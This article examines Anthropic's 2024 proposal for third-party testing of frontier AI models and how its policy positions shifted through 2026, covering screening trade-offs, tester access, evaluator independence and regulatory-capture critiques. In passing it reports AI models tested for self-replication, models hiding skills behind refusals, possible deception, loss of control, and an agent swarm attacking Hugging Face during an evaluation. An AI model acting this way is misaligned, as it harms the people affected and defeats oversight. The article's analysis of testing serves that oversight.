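# Anthropic's 2024 proposal for third-party testing of frontier AI models

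## What Anthropic proposed in March 2024

On 25 March 2024 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*, a position paper calling for third-party testing of frontier models. In third-party testing, someone other than a model's developer tests the model or checks the tests the developer has already run. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and they usually take very large amounts of computing power to train. The paper is not a draft law, but it outlines a testing regime that governments would partly fund and eventually require. Few people replied to it when it came out, and most of the evidence on its merits comes from later disputes over the same ideas.

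### The setting

Governments were already building testing bodies when the essay appeared. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, the UK launched its AI Safety Institute so that developers would not be "marking their own homework", as the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* put it. Eleven countries and the leading developers, including Anthropic, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*. By early 2024 the institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) had begun testing models before their release. During the same summit, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an American counterpart in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), to be housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In February 2024 VentureBeat's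 *White House touts new AI safety consortium* described the source of the American institute's funding as unclear. A group of senators had asked for $10 million the month before.

Governments were also preparing binding rules. In Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) printed that November, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to make companies report the results of their red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP), a common measure of a model's scale. According to CIO Dive, a senior official told reporters that no system then on the market would meet this threshold. The order, which the policy database AGORA now lists as defunct, required companies to hand over their own results but did not provide for anyone else to check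 them. Twelve days before the essay, the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act by 523 votes to 46. The Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* states that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models would have to evaluate them and report incidents, though the Council of member states still had to formally approve the law.

Anthropic had asked for more nine months earlier. In June 2023 it answered a consultation on AI accountability by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that advises the president on telecoms and information policy. Its response, *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, urged the government to mandate external red teaming before the release of any advanced system. Anthropic also suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as a rough trigger for review, a confidential register of large training runs, and a halt to deployment whenever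 a model exceeded a risk threshold without adequate safeguards. The mandate had one condition, which was that good outside red teams had to exist before the law could require them, because nearly all the talent worked inside the labs. Anthropic's shorter public version, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, kept both the mandate and the condition. Two days after the March 2024 essay, the agency published its own recommendations, which also called for independent evaluations (NTIA, 2024).

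### Why not sector rules, or the companies' own tests?

Most products are regulated according to their use, with one agency responsible for medical devices, for example, and another for aircraft. A frontier model has no particular use when it leaves the developer, which is why Anthropic calls such models "everything machines". Products that other firms build on a model inherit some of its abilities and weaknesses. If a hospital's chatbot and a bank's coding assistant run on the same model, a health regulator and a financial regulator could each inspect the product in their own sector carefully without either examining the model itself. Anthropic presents testing of the underlying model as a complement to sector rules.

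For the models of 2024, the proposal lists threats to election integrity, discrimination, and misuse that endangers national security. For later models it adds accidents, such as a model inserting security holes into the code it writes, or taking steps in a long task that contradict what its user wanted. Anthropic admits that such behaviour is hard to measure, and defends early work on tools for measuring it as a form of insurance.

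Anthropic already tested its own models under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a published policy on testing for severe risks and on the safeguards it applies. In the version in force when the essay appeared, Anthropic (2023) promised to evaluate a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power during training, and every three months after that to catch improvements from later adjustments. It also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The policy is mainly about internal testing, and it mentions external audits only in a sketch of a future risk level not yet defined. Some outside testing had still taken place. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* lists several examples: an assessment by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looked for dangerous abilities such as self-copying; a benchmarking project at Stanford; and work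 by a contractor who studied national security misuse. But Anthropic had chosen to take part in each of these, and its *Responsible Capability Scaling* says the company was "unilaterally adopting" the whole policy.

In the essay, Anthropic acknowledges that testing under an RSP is insufficient because it relies on "self-governance decisions made by single, private sector actors". That phrase contains two complaints. Outsiders have little reason to believe a company that grades itself, and a company that adopts no policy faces no test, however well its rivals behave. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had made the first complaint in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), noting that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies and that nobody outside could verify the results.

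Anthropic notes that testing is already compulsory in the food, medicine, car and aerospace industries. This comparison supports requiring tests for AI in principle more than it supports requiring them now, because car regulators know roughly what a crash test should measure, whereas Anthropic concedes that for AI it is "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". It therefore proposes building a prototype of the testing regime and learning from it, which explains the order of its proposed steps.

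### The regime, step by step

Anthropic's proposal would require tests for only a small set of the largest, most computationally intensive AI systems. Anthropic also wants the tests to be light enough that a small company with a large model could pass them without being at a disadvantage.

Industry, government and academia would then have to agree on what a safety test should and should not include. Next, companies would practice running the tests, sometimes with an outside party watching, to learn whether the tests work, whether they are feasible to run, and whether an outsider can validate the results. Outside validation can be difficult. Anthropic had worked with ARC since November 2022 on testing whether a Claude model could survive and spread by itself, and the main lesson was that auditors still relied heavily on the lab's own staff, because the people who build a model know best how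 to bring out its abilities. An independent evaluator (the outside body that does the testing, whether a firm, a non-profit, a university or a government agency) is not fully independent while it needs this much help from the developer's engineers.

The tests would come in two stages. Developers would first run a fast, automated screen on their own systems for a wide range of possible problems. The screen would deliberately lean towards false alarms, because it must avoid passing a real hazard as harmless. Anything it flagged would go on to a slower, more thorough test, probably with human experts trying to draw out the suspect behaviour. None of this was new in March 2024. Under its RSP, Anthropic might give a model a simple multiple-choice test and run the harder evaluation only if the model scored well. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024),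 published six weeks before the essay, likewise describes "broad but shallow" automated tests that show expert red-teamers where to investigate further.

A hypothetical example shows the downside of erring towards false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 checks on a model, and 10 of them involve a real hazard. The developer can use a cautious screen or a lenient one.

| Invented example: 1,000 checks, 10 real hazards | Cautious screen | Lenient screen |
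|---|---|---|
| Share of real hazards it flags | 99% | 80% |
| Share of the 990 harmless cases it flags | 10% | 1% |
| Real hazards sent to experts | 9.9 | 8 |
| Harmless cases sent to experts | 99 | 9.9 |
| Total sent to experts | about 109 | about 18 |
| Real hazards missed | 0.1 | 2 |

The cautious screen misses almost no hazards, but about ten out of every eleven cases it sends to the experts turn out to be harmless. Compared with the lenient screen, it requires 91 more expert examinations and finds roughly two more hazards, so finding each extra hazard takes about 48 examinations. If an examination takes 40 hours (also an invented figure), the cautious screen requires about 4,360 hours of expert work, more than two working years for one person, against 720 hours for the lenient one. A company with thousands of employees would barely notice the difference, but a start-up might. Anthropic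 is referring to this trade-off when it asks for a balance between the assurance of safety and ease of administration, since easy tests that measure safety badly achieve nothing, and accurate tests that are hard to run favour whoever has the most money.

Forty-eight examinations are well worth doing when the hazard is help with a biological weapon, but probably not when it is a tendency to give mildly biased career advice. This suggests that the screen's setting should vary by risk, which Anthropic does not discuss.

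The example also makes the method look better than it is, because it assumes that somebody knows there are 10 hazards. In practice nobody does, so nobody can calculate that a screen catches 99% of them. Anthropic acknowledged in its RSP that no one could put a true upper limit on what a generative model can do, and that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test of a dangerous skill while still having the skill. If refusals were counted as inability, the screen would flag few cases and appear efficient. The experts couldn't catch the hazards it missed, because they see only what the screen has flagged, and in this design the developer runs the screen. The method therefore depends heavily on another part of the proposal, in which trusted third parties audit the companies' testing procedures and run tests of their own.

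Anthropic wants lawmakers to eventually mandate particular tests, but only where companies have poor incentives to govern themselves and the gain in public safety outweighs the burden. It wants few mandatory tests, partly because it fears that a long list would lead to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. The agencies that oversee and validate the tests would need more money, because building a good test is slow, expensive, technical work. Anthropic had already asked for more funding in 2023, when its paper *An AI Policy Tool for Today* recommended giving NIST's AI programmes $15 million more than they had received the year before.

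### Who would test what

Anthropic expected many testers with different roles. Private firms would build evaluations under contract, as the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had already done for Anthropic, and might also run legally required tests, much as accounting firms audit company books. University researchers, many of whom already had free or subsidised access to models, could run their own testing programmes, some under government supervision. Government agencies would run relatively few tests themselves.

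Anthropic would begin with national security, where the questions are fairly concrete. Tests would check whether a model can meaningfully speed up the making of a biological weapon or carry out a complex cyberattack. Governments are well suited to this testing because some of the knowledge it requires is secret. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that only governments can run evaluations of this kind. Under the 2023 executive order, the US Energy Department was already due to develop tools for spotting nuclear, biological and chemical threats in the output of AI models. Anthropic says that if a test found such an ability in one of its models, it would change how it released the model and make sure the relevant agencies knew. It might remove the ability from the widely available version or restrict it to customers whose identity it had verified.

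The same tests would apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. Anthropic sells access to closed models and admits in the essay that it is "not an impartial actor" on this question. This is one reason it wants someone else to define which misuses count.

The essay mentions two further ideas only briefly. One is mutual recognition, under which a country accepts the results of another country's tests, so that a developer need not repeat similar evaluations in London, Brussels and Washington. Anthropic explained its motive in the 2023 comment, where it feared a patchwork of competing national certificates. Mutual recognition would save the most effort if countries first agreed on what the tests measure, so the essay pairs it with shared standards. The other idea, which appears only in a footnote, is the regulatory market,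 in which private evaluators, authorised and inspected by the government, compete to test companies. Competition might produce better tests faster than a single agency could, but it might equally reward evaluators who pass everybody, so the arrangement depends mostly on the government's inspections. The footnote describes only developers buying and selling testing services and competing to build safer systems, and does not mention inspectors.

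### What Anthropic promised, and what it left open

Anthropic undertook to do five things itself:

- build a prototype of the testing regime by carrying out its RSP, and share what it learned
- try out third-party assessment of its models, through contractors and government partners
- deepen its own red teaming of frontier models, to give itself and others a clearer view of the risks
- lobby governments to fund the bodies that could support testing, such as NIST and the US AI Safety Institute
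- encourage governments to build national research clouds, shared computing facilities on which academics and officials could study frontier models and develop their own

These commitments are modest. In the one most relevant to the essay's subject, Anthropic promises to experiment with outside assessment, but it gives no date, names no evaluator and does not undertake to have every new model assessed.

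The regime has similar gaps. Anthropic gives no compute threshold for the "narrow set" of systems, names no regulator, and sets no pass mark or penalties. It also does not say how much access testers would have to a model. In 2023, however, Anthropic had insisted that auditors needed more than an ordinary customer's access and had to be able to fine-tune a model (train it further on data they choose) to find out what it can do.

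Anthropic has a respectable reason for some of this. It observes that regulations are hard to remove once passed, so it says it argues for a "minimal viable policy". Practice runs are supposed to reveal which tests work, so it would be odd to fix the pass marks beforehand. That explanation fits the threshold less well, because Anthropic had proposed 10²⁶ FLOP in June 2023, admittedly as a stopgap until better measures of capability were available, and the White House had since written the same number into the executive order.

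The essay's largest omission is that it does not say what happens when a model fails. Anthropic expects that some form of third-party testing will ultimately be "a legal requirement for widely deploying AI models". That could mean only that a developer must have the tests done before release, whatever the results. It could also mean that the model must pass, in which case someone needs the authority to block its release. The 2023 comment took the stronger view and proposed halting deployment above a risk threshold, but the essay gives no one that authority. Government testers at the time did not have it either. The UK AI Safety Institute described itself as a supplementary layer of oversight that was not responsible for release decisions and did not intend to declare any system safe.

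## How testing rules could fail, and what critics say

Anthropic left much of the testing regime open partly because it feared bad rules as well as untested models. It worried that tests could be too easy to mean anything or too expensive for small companies. It also worried that a major accident could push governments into hasty, extreme measures, which it expected to be the "worst of both worlds", both stifling and ineffective. Rules also tend to pile up because they are hard to repeal.

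Avoiding one of these failures can cause another. A government that waits for good tests won't write a bad one into law, but it may have no plan when an accident happens. Anthropic proposes to start building tests immediately and to legislate sparingly. This is the idea behind its "minimal viable policy". The phrase echoes the software industry's "minimum viable product", the simplest version that customers can use and the maker can learn from. A regulator must be able to enforce the policy, and companies must be able to comply with it. If rules are easier to add than to remove, a law that requires too little is a less serious mistake than one that requires too much.

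That reasoning holds only while rules stay easy to add, and AI companies gain political influence as they grow. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. If a legislature delays the harder rules until the tests are ready, the industry may by then be able to block them. Anthropic also omits an obvious remedy for the accumulation of rules, the sunset clause, under which a rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it. Still, its fear of hurried rules was reasonable. By July 2026, worries about cyberattacks had twice driven US officials to what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called improvised regulation, first over Anthropic's models and then over one of OpenAI's.

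Some critics think even a minimal law comes too early. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that nobody yet knows enough about the technology's shape or economics to govern it. One of Ball's worries is that early laws will lock in the use of computing power to select which models to regulate, when they should select companies instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, also recommends that a frontier AI law cover large developers instead of particular models. Suppose a training run at the legal threshold costs $100 million and the price of computing halves every two years (both figures are invented). Six years later the same run would cost $12.5 million, and a rule meant for the largest developers would apply to start-ups. Anthropic's wording, the "most computationally-intensive" systems, is relative, so it avoids this problem, but only if somebody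 keeps updating the threshold.

### Capture, and who pays the evaluators

Anthropic concedes that a rich and motivated company can capture any form of policy. It argues that testing still reduces the danger by building expertise outside the large companies. A government that can measure a model's abilities does not have to take the developer's word for them. Anthropic is warier of industry-led consortia, which may favour approaches that are expensive for every company. Small companies often can't absorb costs that large ones can.

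Research on industry influence supports part of this argument. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in January and February 2024, just before the essay appeared, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They do not consider a rule captured if it serves the public, even if big companies like it. In nine interviews, experts cited "information management", in which companies withhold or select what officials learn about their models. Independent testing would directly weaken this practice. It would do less about agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews, because someone must first decide what is worth testing. Wei and colleagues cite Anthropic's own RSP as an example of agenda-setting, though they add that such policies can be beneficial. When Anthropic offers to prototype a national testing regime by carrying out its RSP, it is also proposing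 the starting point for everyone else.

Anthropic's argument also requires evaluators who do not depend on the companies they test. But the private firms in its plan would work under contract, and an evaluator has a reason not to be the strictest on the market if its client pays it and can replace it. Wei and colleagues heard this worry about AI auditors. They also heard that auditors attend the same events as the people they check and may come to share their outlook, as happened in finance before 2008. One of their experts suggested independent funding for auditors. For example, companies could pay a levy into a common fund, and the regulator could assign the evaluators. The public money that Anthropic asks for would help government and university testers, but Anthropic does not say in the essay who should pay or choose the private ones.

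Staffing is another difficulty, because most experts in frontier AI safety still work at the companies that build the models, as an article in Fortune (2026) observed. An evaluator will therefore hire from the labs, and some of its employees may hope to return to them. Banning such moves would protect the evaluator's independence but deprive it of people who know how the models work.

### The reception in 2024, and what testers would see

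The essay drew little direct response in 2024. The main responses were a summary in the trade press and a reader's comment under a copy posted on a discussion site for alignment researchers. The reader liked much of the essay, including its candour about wanting a minimal policy, but asked why Anthropic wrote "testing" when most people in the field were saying "auditing". A test examines a model, whereas an audit can also examine the developer's records and procedures and check whether it did what it promised. Anthropic's proposal includes some of both, so the choice of word matters less than the reader's other question, which was why the essay did not mention how much access testers would get.

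With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, as a customer does. Such testing can prove that a model is capable of something harmful, but not that it is incapable of it. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts (again an invented rate). A tester who asks 100 times has a less than 10% chance of seeing that answer, and would need to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance. If a million users each asked once, about 1,000 of them would get it.

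Grey-box access exposes part of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. A tester can then see that the model nearly complied with a request it refused, without repeating the prompt until it does comply. White-box access exposes everything, including the trained parameters. The tester can look for internal signals that accompany deception, calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to make the model comply, and fine-tune the model to find out which skills it has but refuses to use.

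The reader would have liked Anthropic to promise auditors its documentation, data and methods, or to work on secure systems for giving them grey-box and white-box access. Documents can reveal things that are hard to find in the model, such as whether a test's questions were in the training data. Others in the field held similar views. Wei and colleagues cite *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others, including two of their own group. Anthropic had said much the same in 2023, when it wanted auditors to be able to fine-tune models, so its silence on access nine months later is odd. One plausible reason is security, since each outsider with access to a model's parameters is another way they could leak. But if the developer can decide who gets access, an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result risks losing it.

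### Do testing rules protect the companies already on top?

Later, harsher criticism targeted Anthropic's lobbying in general rather than the 2024 essay. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI "czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that Vice President JD Vance had hinted at the same suspicion that February, suggesting that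 AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors.

The economics behind the charge are sound. Suppose the required tests cost every company $20 million a year (an invented figure). That would be 40% of revenue for a start-up earning $50 million, but 0.03% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* The rules might also add little to Anthropic's costs, because it already tests its models under its RSP. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, adds that anyone with so much money at stake in the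 AI race deserves some scepticism when asking for aggressive regulation.

Some supporters of regulation share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Others, including Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complain that Anthropic asks for too little. Mowshowitz thought a leaked 2026 draft bill was "not clearly superior to passing nothing".

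Anthropic's best defence is the essay's narrow scope. A start-up earning $50 million would probably never train one of the few largest models, so it would have no testing obligations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued similarly in an August 2026 post on X that the company tries to design proposals that slow frontier developers and help smaller ones. His examples include SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* (Newcomer and Dotan, 2026) points to comparable size limits in Anthropic's 2026 proposal.

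Exemptions like these would cover the company that pays 40% in the invented example, but a company with revenue just over $500 million would still pay 4% of its revenue, about 130 times Anthropic's share. The exemptions protect start-ups better than they protect mid-sized challengers, the companies closest to threatening the leaders. Amodei's other suggestion, which the 2024 essay does not include, is to test frontier models more strictly than those behind them. This addresses the problem more directly because the cost would rise with a model's capabilities.

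Wei and colleagues offer some evidence against the capture charge. Most of their experts feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three interviews touched on companies using policy against competitors. One of those three experts thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another doubted that AI companies were seeking such barriers because they had not yet managed to commercialise their products, a reason that no longer holds. The sample was also small and not random, and the interviews predate nearly all of the lobbying that Sacks objects to.

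Axios reported that by the summer of 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favoured outside testing. That doesn't settle the matter either, since they might agree because the danger is real or because all three companies can afford the tests. Kahn thinks the public benefit matters more than the motive. Restaurant chains probably cope with food safety rules more easily than family restaurants do. Yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few people would want to abolish the rules.

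By August 2026, Sacks was objecting to any AI regulator, which he called a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He wrote that models would wait in line for approval while China, without such constraints, moved ahead. Steven Sinofsky, who spent decades leading products at Microsoft, argued in July 2026 on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it, and that existing laws may already cover many of the risks (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Steven Sinofsky*). Trying out tests before legislating would partly address Sinofsky's objection, because it is a way to learn about the technology. It wouldn't address Sacks's concern about delay, since Anthropic set no limit on how long a test could hold up a release.

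These critics have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser, and list Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. Anthropic admits that it also has a stake, which is to its credit but does not make it impartial. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, Leicht writes that because Anthropic campaigns for particular policies, its opponents discount the evidence it publishes about risk, even when that evidence is sound. This is a good argument for third-party testing, since people who distrust Anthropic's warnings have the most reason to want someone else to do the testing.

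### Open-weight models

The charge of regulatory capture is most serious for open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic's closed ones. Anthropic writes that the vast majority of AI systems in 2024, perhaps all of them, were safe to release openly, and it credits open publication with much of the field's progress. But it says that if future models can cause serious harm, the norms for releasing the most capable ones will have to change.

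Suppose a test finds that a model can help with a serious misuse. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add classifiers, which are programs that detect and block that misuse. It can also restrict fine-tuning to customers who have proved their identity and signed a contract. These safeguards fail once the parameters are public, because anyone who downloads them can run or fine-tune the model without the classifiers or a contract. Anthropic would therefore ask open-weight developers to train the model itself to resist the misuse, even after other people fine-tune it. It calls such measures "inherently very costly" but necessary. In a footnote, it says third parties can easily fine-tune an open model for phishing or hacking, and implies that a technique for preventing this has yet to be invented.

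So the same test would burden the two kinds of developer very differently. Anthropic could pass by adding controls around its product, whereas an open-weight rival might first have to solve a research problem. Anthropic concedes that its ideas about open models are prone to regulatory capture. After Anthropic publicised a cyberattack that used AI, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the warning a way to manipulate legislators into limiting open-source models, according to Fortune. Sacks makes a similar accusation.

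Testing rules would burden open-weight developers more, but this does not prove that Anthropic had a commercial motive. The burden is unequal because nobody can recall a published model, and that would be true whoever wrote the proposal. Anthropic also leaves out an advantage of open release, which is that it gives every tester white-box access without anyone's permission and so makes evaluators less dependent on developers. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models, and he supports testing them as they approach the frontier. He doubts that these models do much to spread power, since running them still takes a lot of computing hardware.

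Even a neutral evaluator would have to decide how hard to attack an open model before calling it safe. A model that withstands $1,000 of hostile fine-tuning may fail after $100,000 of it, so the choice of budget could decide whether the model passes. Anthropic says it lacks the legitimacy to set such limits and would leave them to trusted third parties.

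## How Anthropic's position changed from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 essay did not propose giving anyone the power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic has since had to take a position on that power several times, as legislators introduced bills and its models improved, and its position has varied.

### From SB 1047 to transparency laws

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The audit was close to what the essay had asked for, but in July 2024, less than four months after the essay, Anthropic told the legislature that it would support the bill only with amendments. It mainly objected to enforcement before any harm had happened, which would have let the state sue a developer because its precautions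 looked inadequate. Anthropic preferred to let companies write their own plans and to hold them liable after a catastrophe, when a court would take the quality of the plan into account. It also wanted to drop the new state body that would have overseen frontier models.

Legislators adopted many of these changes. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

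Anthropic's objections are consistent with the concern about premature rules in the essay, but they are hard to reconcile with its comparison to food, medicine, cars and aircraft, where regulators act without waiting for a disaster. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the largest harms. A company worth $10 billion loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $10 billion one, because either would bankrupt it.

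In 2025 Anthropic turned to transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It supported California's SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and later similar laws in New York and Illinois. It also opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI without replacing their laws with a federal one. SB 53 does not require outside testing, so it requires less than the essay proposed. Under a disclosure law, the public sees what a company reports about its own tests, a form of self-governance the essay had called insufficient.

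In February 2026 Anthropic revised its RSP and dropped its unilateral promise to pause training. It reasoned that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on. That is a respectable argument for a law that binds every developer. The revision also makes any law Anthropic proposes more important, because the RSP no longer assures outsiders that the company would stop.

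### Amodei's explanation

Anthropic returned to calling for mandatory testing in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives two reasons why it had asked for less in the meantime. First, most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology, and measures such as disclosure rules and export controls on chips seemed to be all that was politically possible. Second, nobody knew enough about the risks. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, or misbehave dangerously by itself, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei argues that a law written then could easily have created pointless compliance work while missing the most important dangers. The turning point was Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model whose hacking abilities convinced Amodei that the risks had arrived.

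The essay responded to the same uncertainty about how to test by proposing to practise testing, with outsiders watching and public money going to the testers. Transparency laws provide little of that practice. Two years later, Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", roughly what it said about outside red teams in 2023. Governments bear much of the blame for that, and Anthropic did lobby for their testing bodies. Still, Amodei makes the company's move towards transparency look more direct than it was. He presents transparency as its considered answer to the uncertainty of 2023 and 2024, and does not mention the conditional testing mandate that Anthropic was urging in June 2023.

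Amodei goes well beyond the essay on one point. He wants frontier models to undergo technical testing and auditing, in a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration's for aircraft, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that falls short. The essay mentioned a regulatory market only in a footnote, but Amodei now presents it as one of two main options for organising the testing (the other is a government agency). This time he says the government would authorise and inspect the private evaluators.

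### The Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic published the details the same month in its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would regulate only developers that build models taking more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one Anthropic suggested in 2023, so it covers more models, but the financial test excludes universities and start-ups that cross it. The spending criterion covers well-funded laboratories that have nothing to sell yet. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

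The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, AI systems that escape human control, and AI-run research that could speed up the other three. It leaves out election integrity and discrimination, which were prominent in the essay. Anthropic says it chose risks that are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Discrimination by a hospital's chatbot is a real harm but probably not hard to reverse, and the framework would leave states free to legislate on it. A narrower list gives evaluators a more definite job and officials fewer pretexts for blocking a model they dislike. But anyone who backed the essay because they were worried about biased lending or faked election material would find no testing for either in the framework.

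Covered developers would test their own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. Starting within six months of the law's enactment, they would also have to regularly engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the developer's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review stating whether the developer had redacted too much from the public version and whether it disagreed with the developer's estimate of each risk. It could generally publish what it liked, including complaints about how the developer had treated it, as long as it protected confidential information. These terms address much of the 2024 complaint about access, but do not settle whether an evaluator could fine-tune a model or inspect its parameters.

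Anthropic also addresses who chooses and pays the evaluators, which the essay had ignored. It warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. Its suggested remedies include government ratings of evaluators, random assignment of the best-rated ones to developers, and a common fund to pay them. Evaluators would certify their independence, and their staff might have to wait before taking a job at a developer.

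Anthropic sets out several options for giving a government agency the power to block models. The agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying further models until it had corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could require the agency to go through a court. They could also prohibit it from acting on its own view of the risk, so that it would need one of these grounds. A lenient evaluator could then leave the government unable to act unless the agency could show that the evaluation itself was defective, so the safeguards against evaluator shopping are essential to the scheme.

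### The leaked bill

That autumn Anthropic circulated a draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft has an empty section for Congress's findings, blanks in place of several penalties, and no mention of Anthropic. But Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, soon described the draft on X as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language.

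| | March 2024 essay | June 2026 framework | Draft leaked in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A "narrow set" of the most computationally intensive systems | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | A 10²⁵ FLOP line and a $500 million revenue test |
| Risks | Elections, discrimination, national security misuse; later, accidents | Biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, automated research | Blocking only for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
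| Evaluators' credentials | "Trusted" third parties, with no standard for trust | Published standards, possibly licences and ratings | Evaluators certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department |
| Evaluators' pay | Not settled | Government money or a common fund | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Urgent reports | None | Developers report serious incidents within 15 days | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
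| Power to block | Nobody has it | Several options, with or without a court | A federal court only, for risks above $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured |
| State laws | Not discussed | Federal law displaces them only if it is at least as strong as the framework, and then narrowly | Federal law displaces state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

Some of these differences are to be expected when a list of options becomes a bill. Anthropic had to choose a blocking procedure, and court enforcement was one of the options it had listed. The changes to the evaluators are harder to explain this way, because self-certification and payment by the developer bring back the danger that Anthropic had warned about in June.

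Under the blocking procedure, an evaluator that concludes a model poses an imminent risk has three days to tell the Commerce Department. Commerce must then petition a federal court in Washington. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that Commerce must make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The court defers to neither the evaluator nor Commerce. If Commerce persuades it, the court can suspend the model for an initial 45 days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that no other agency or official could suspend the model.

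The danger must be foreseeable and imminent as well as large. Amodei's own warnings are an example of how demanding that is. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Amodei wrote about the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay from the same month as the draft's last edit. He said that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. Under the draft, Commerce could not have gone to court over the minimal damage from the July attack. It would have had to wait until a model was about to do something far worse, and then prove that to a judge.

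### The case that Anthropic asks for too little

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, and mostly preferred the House bill, which sets standards and licensing requirements for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote on X that without them auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had made nearly the same argument in its framework, which makes the draft's omission of these requirements hard to defend on the merits.

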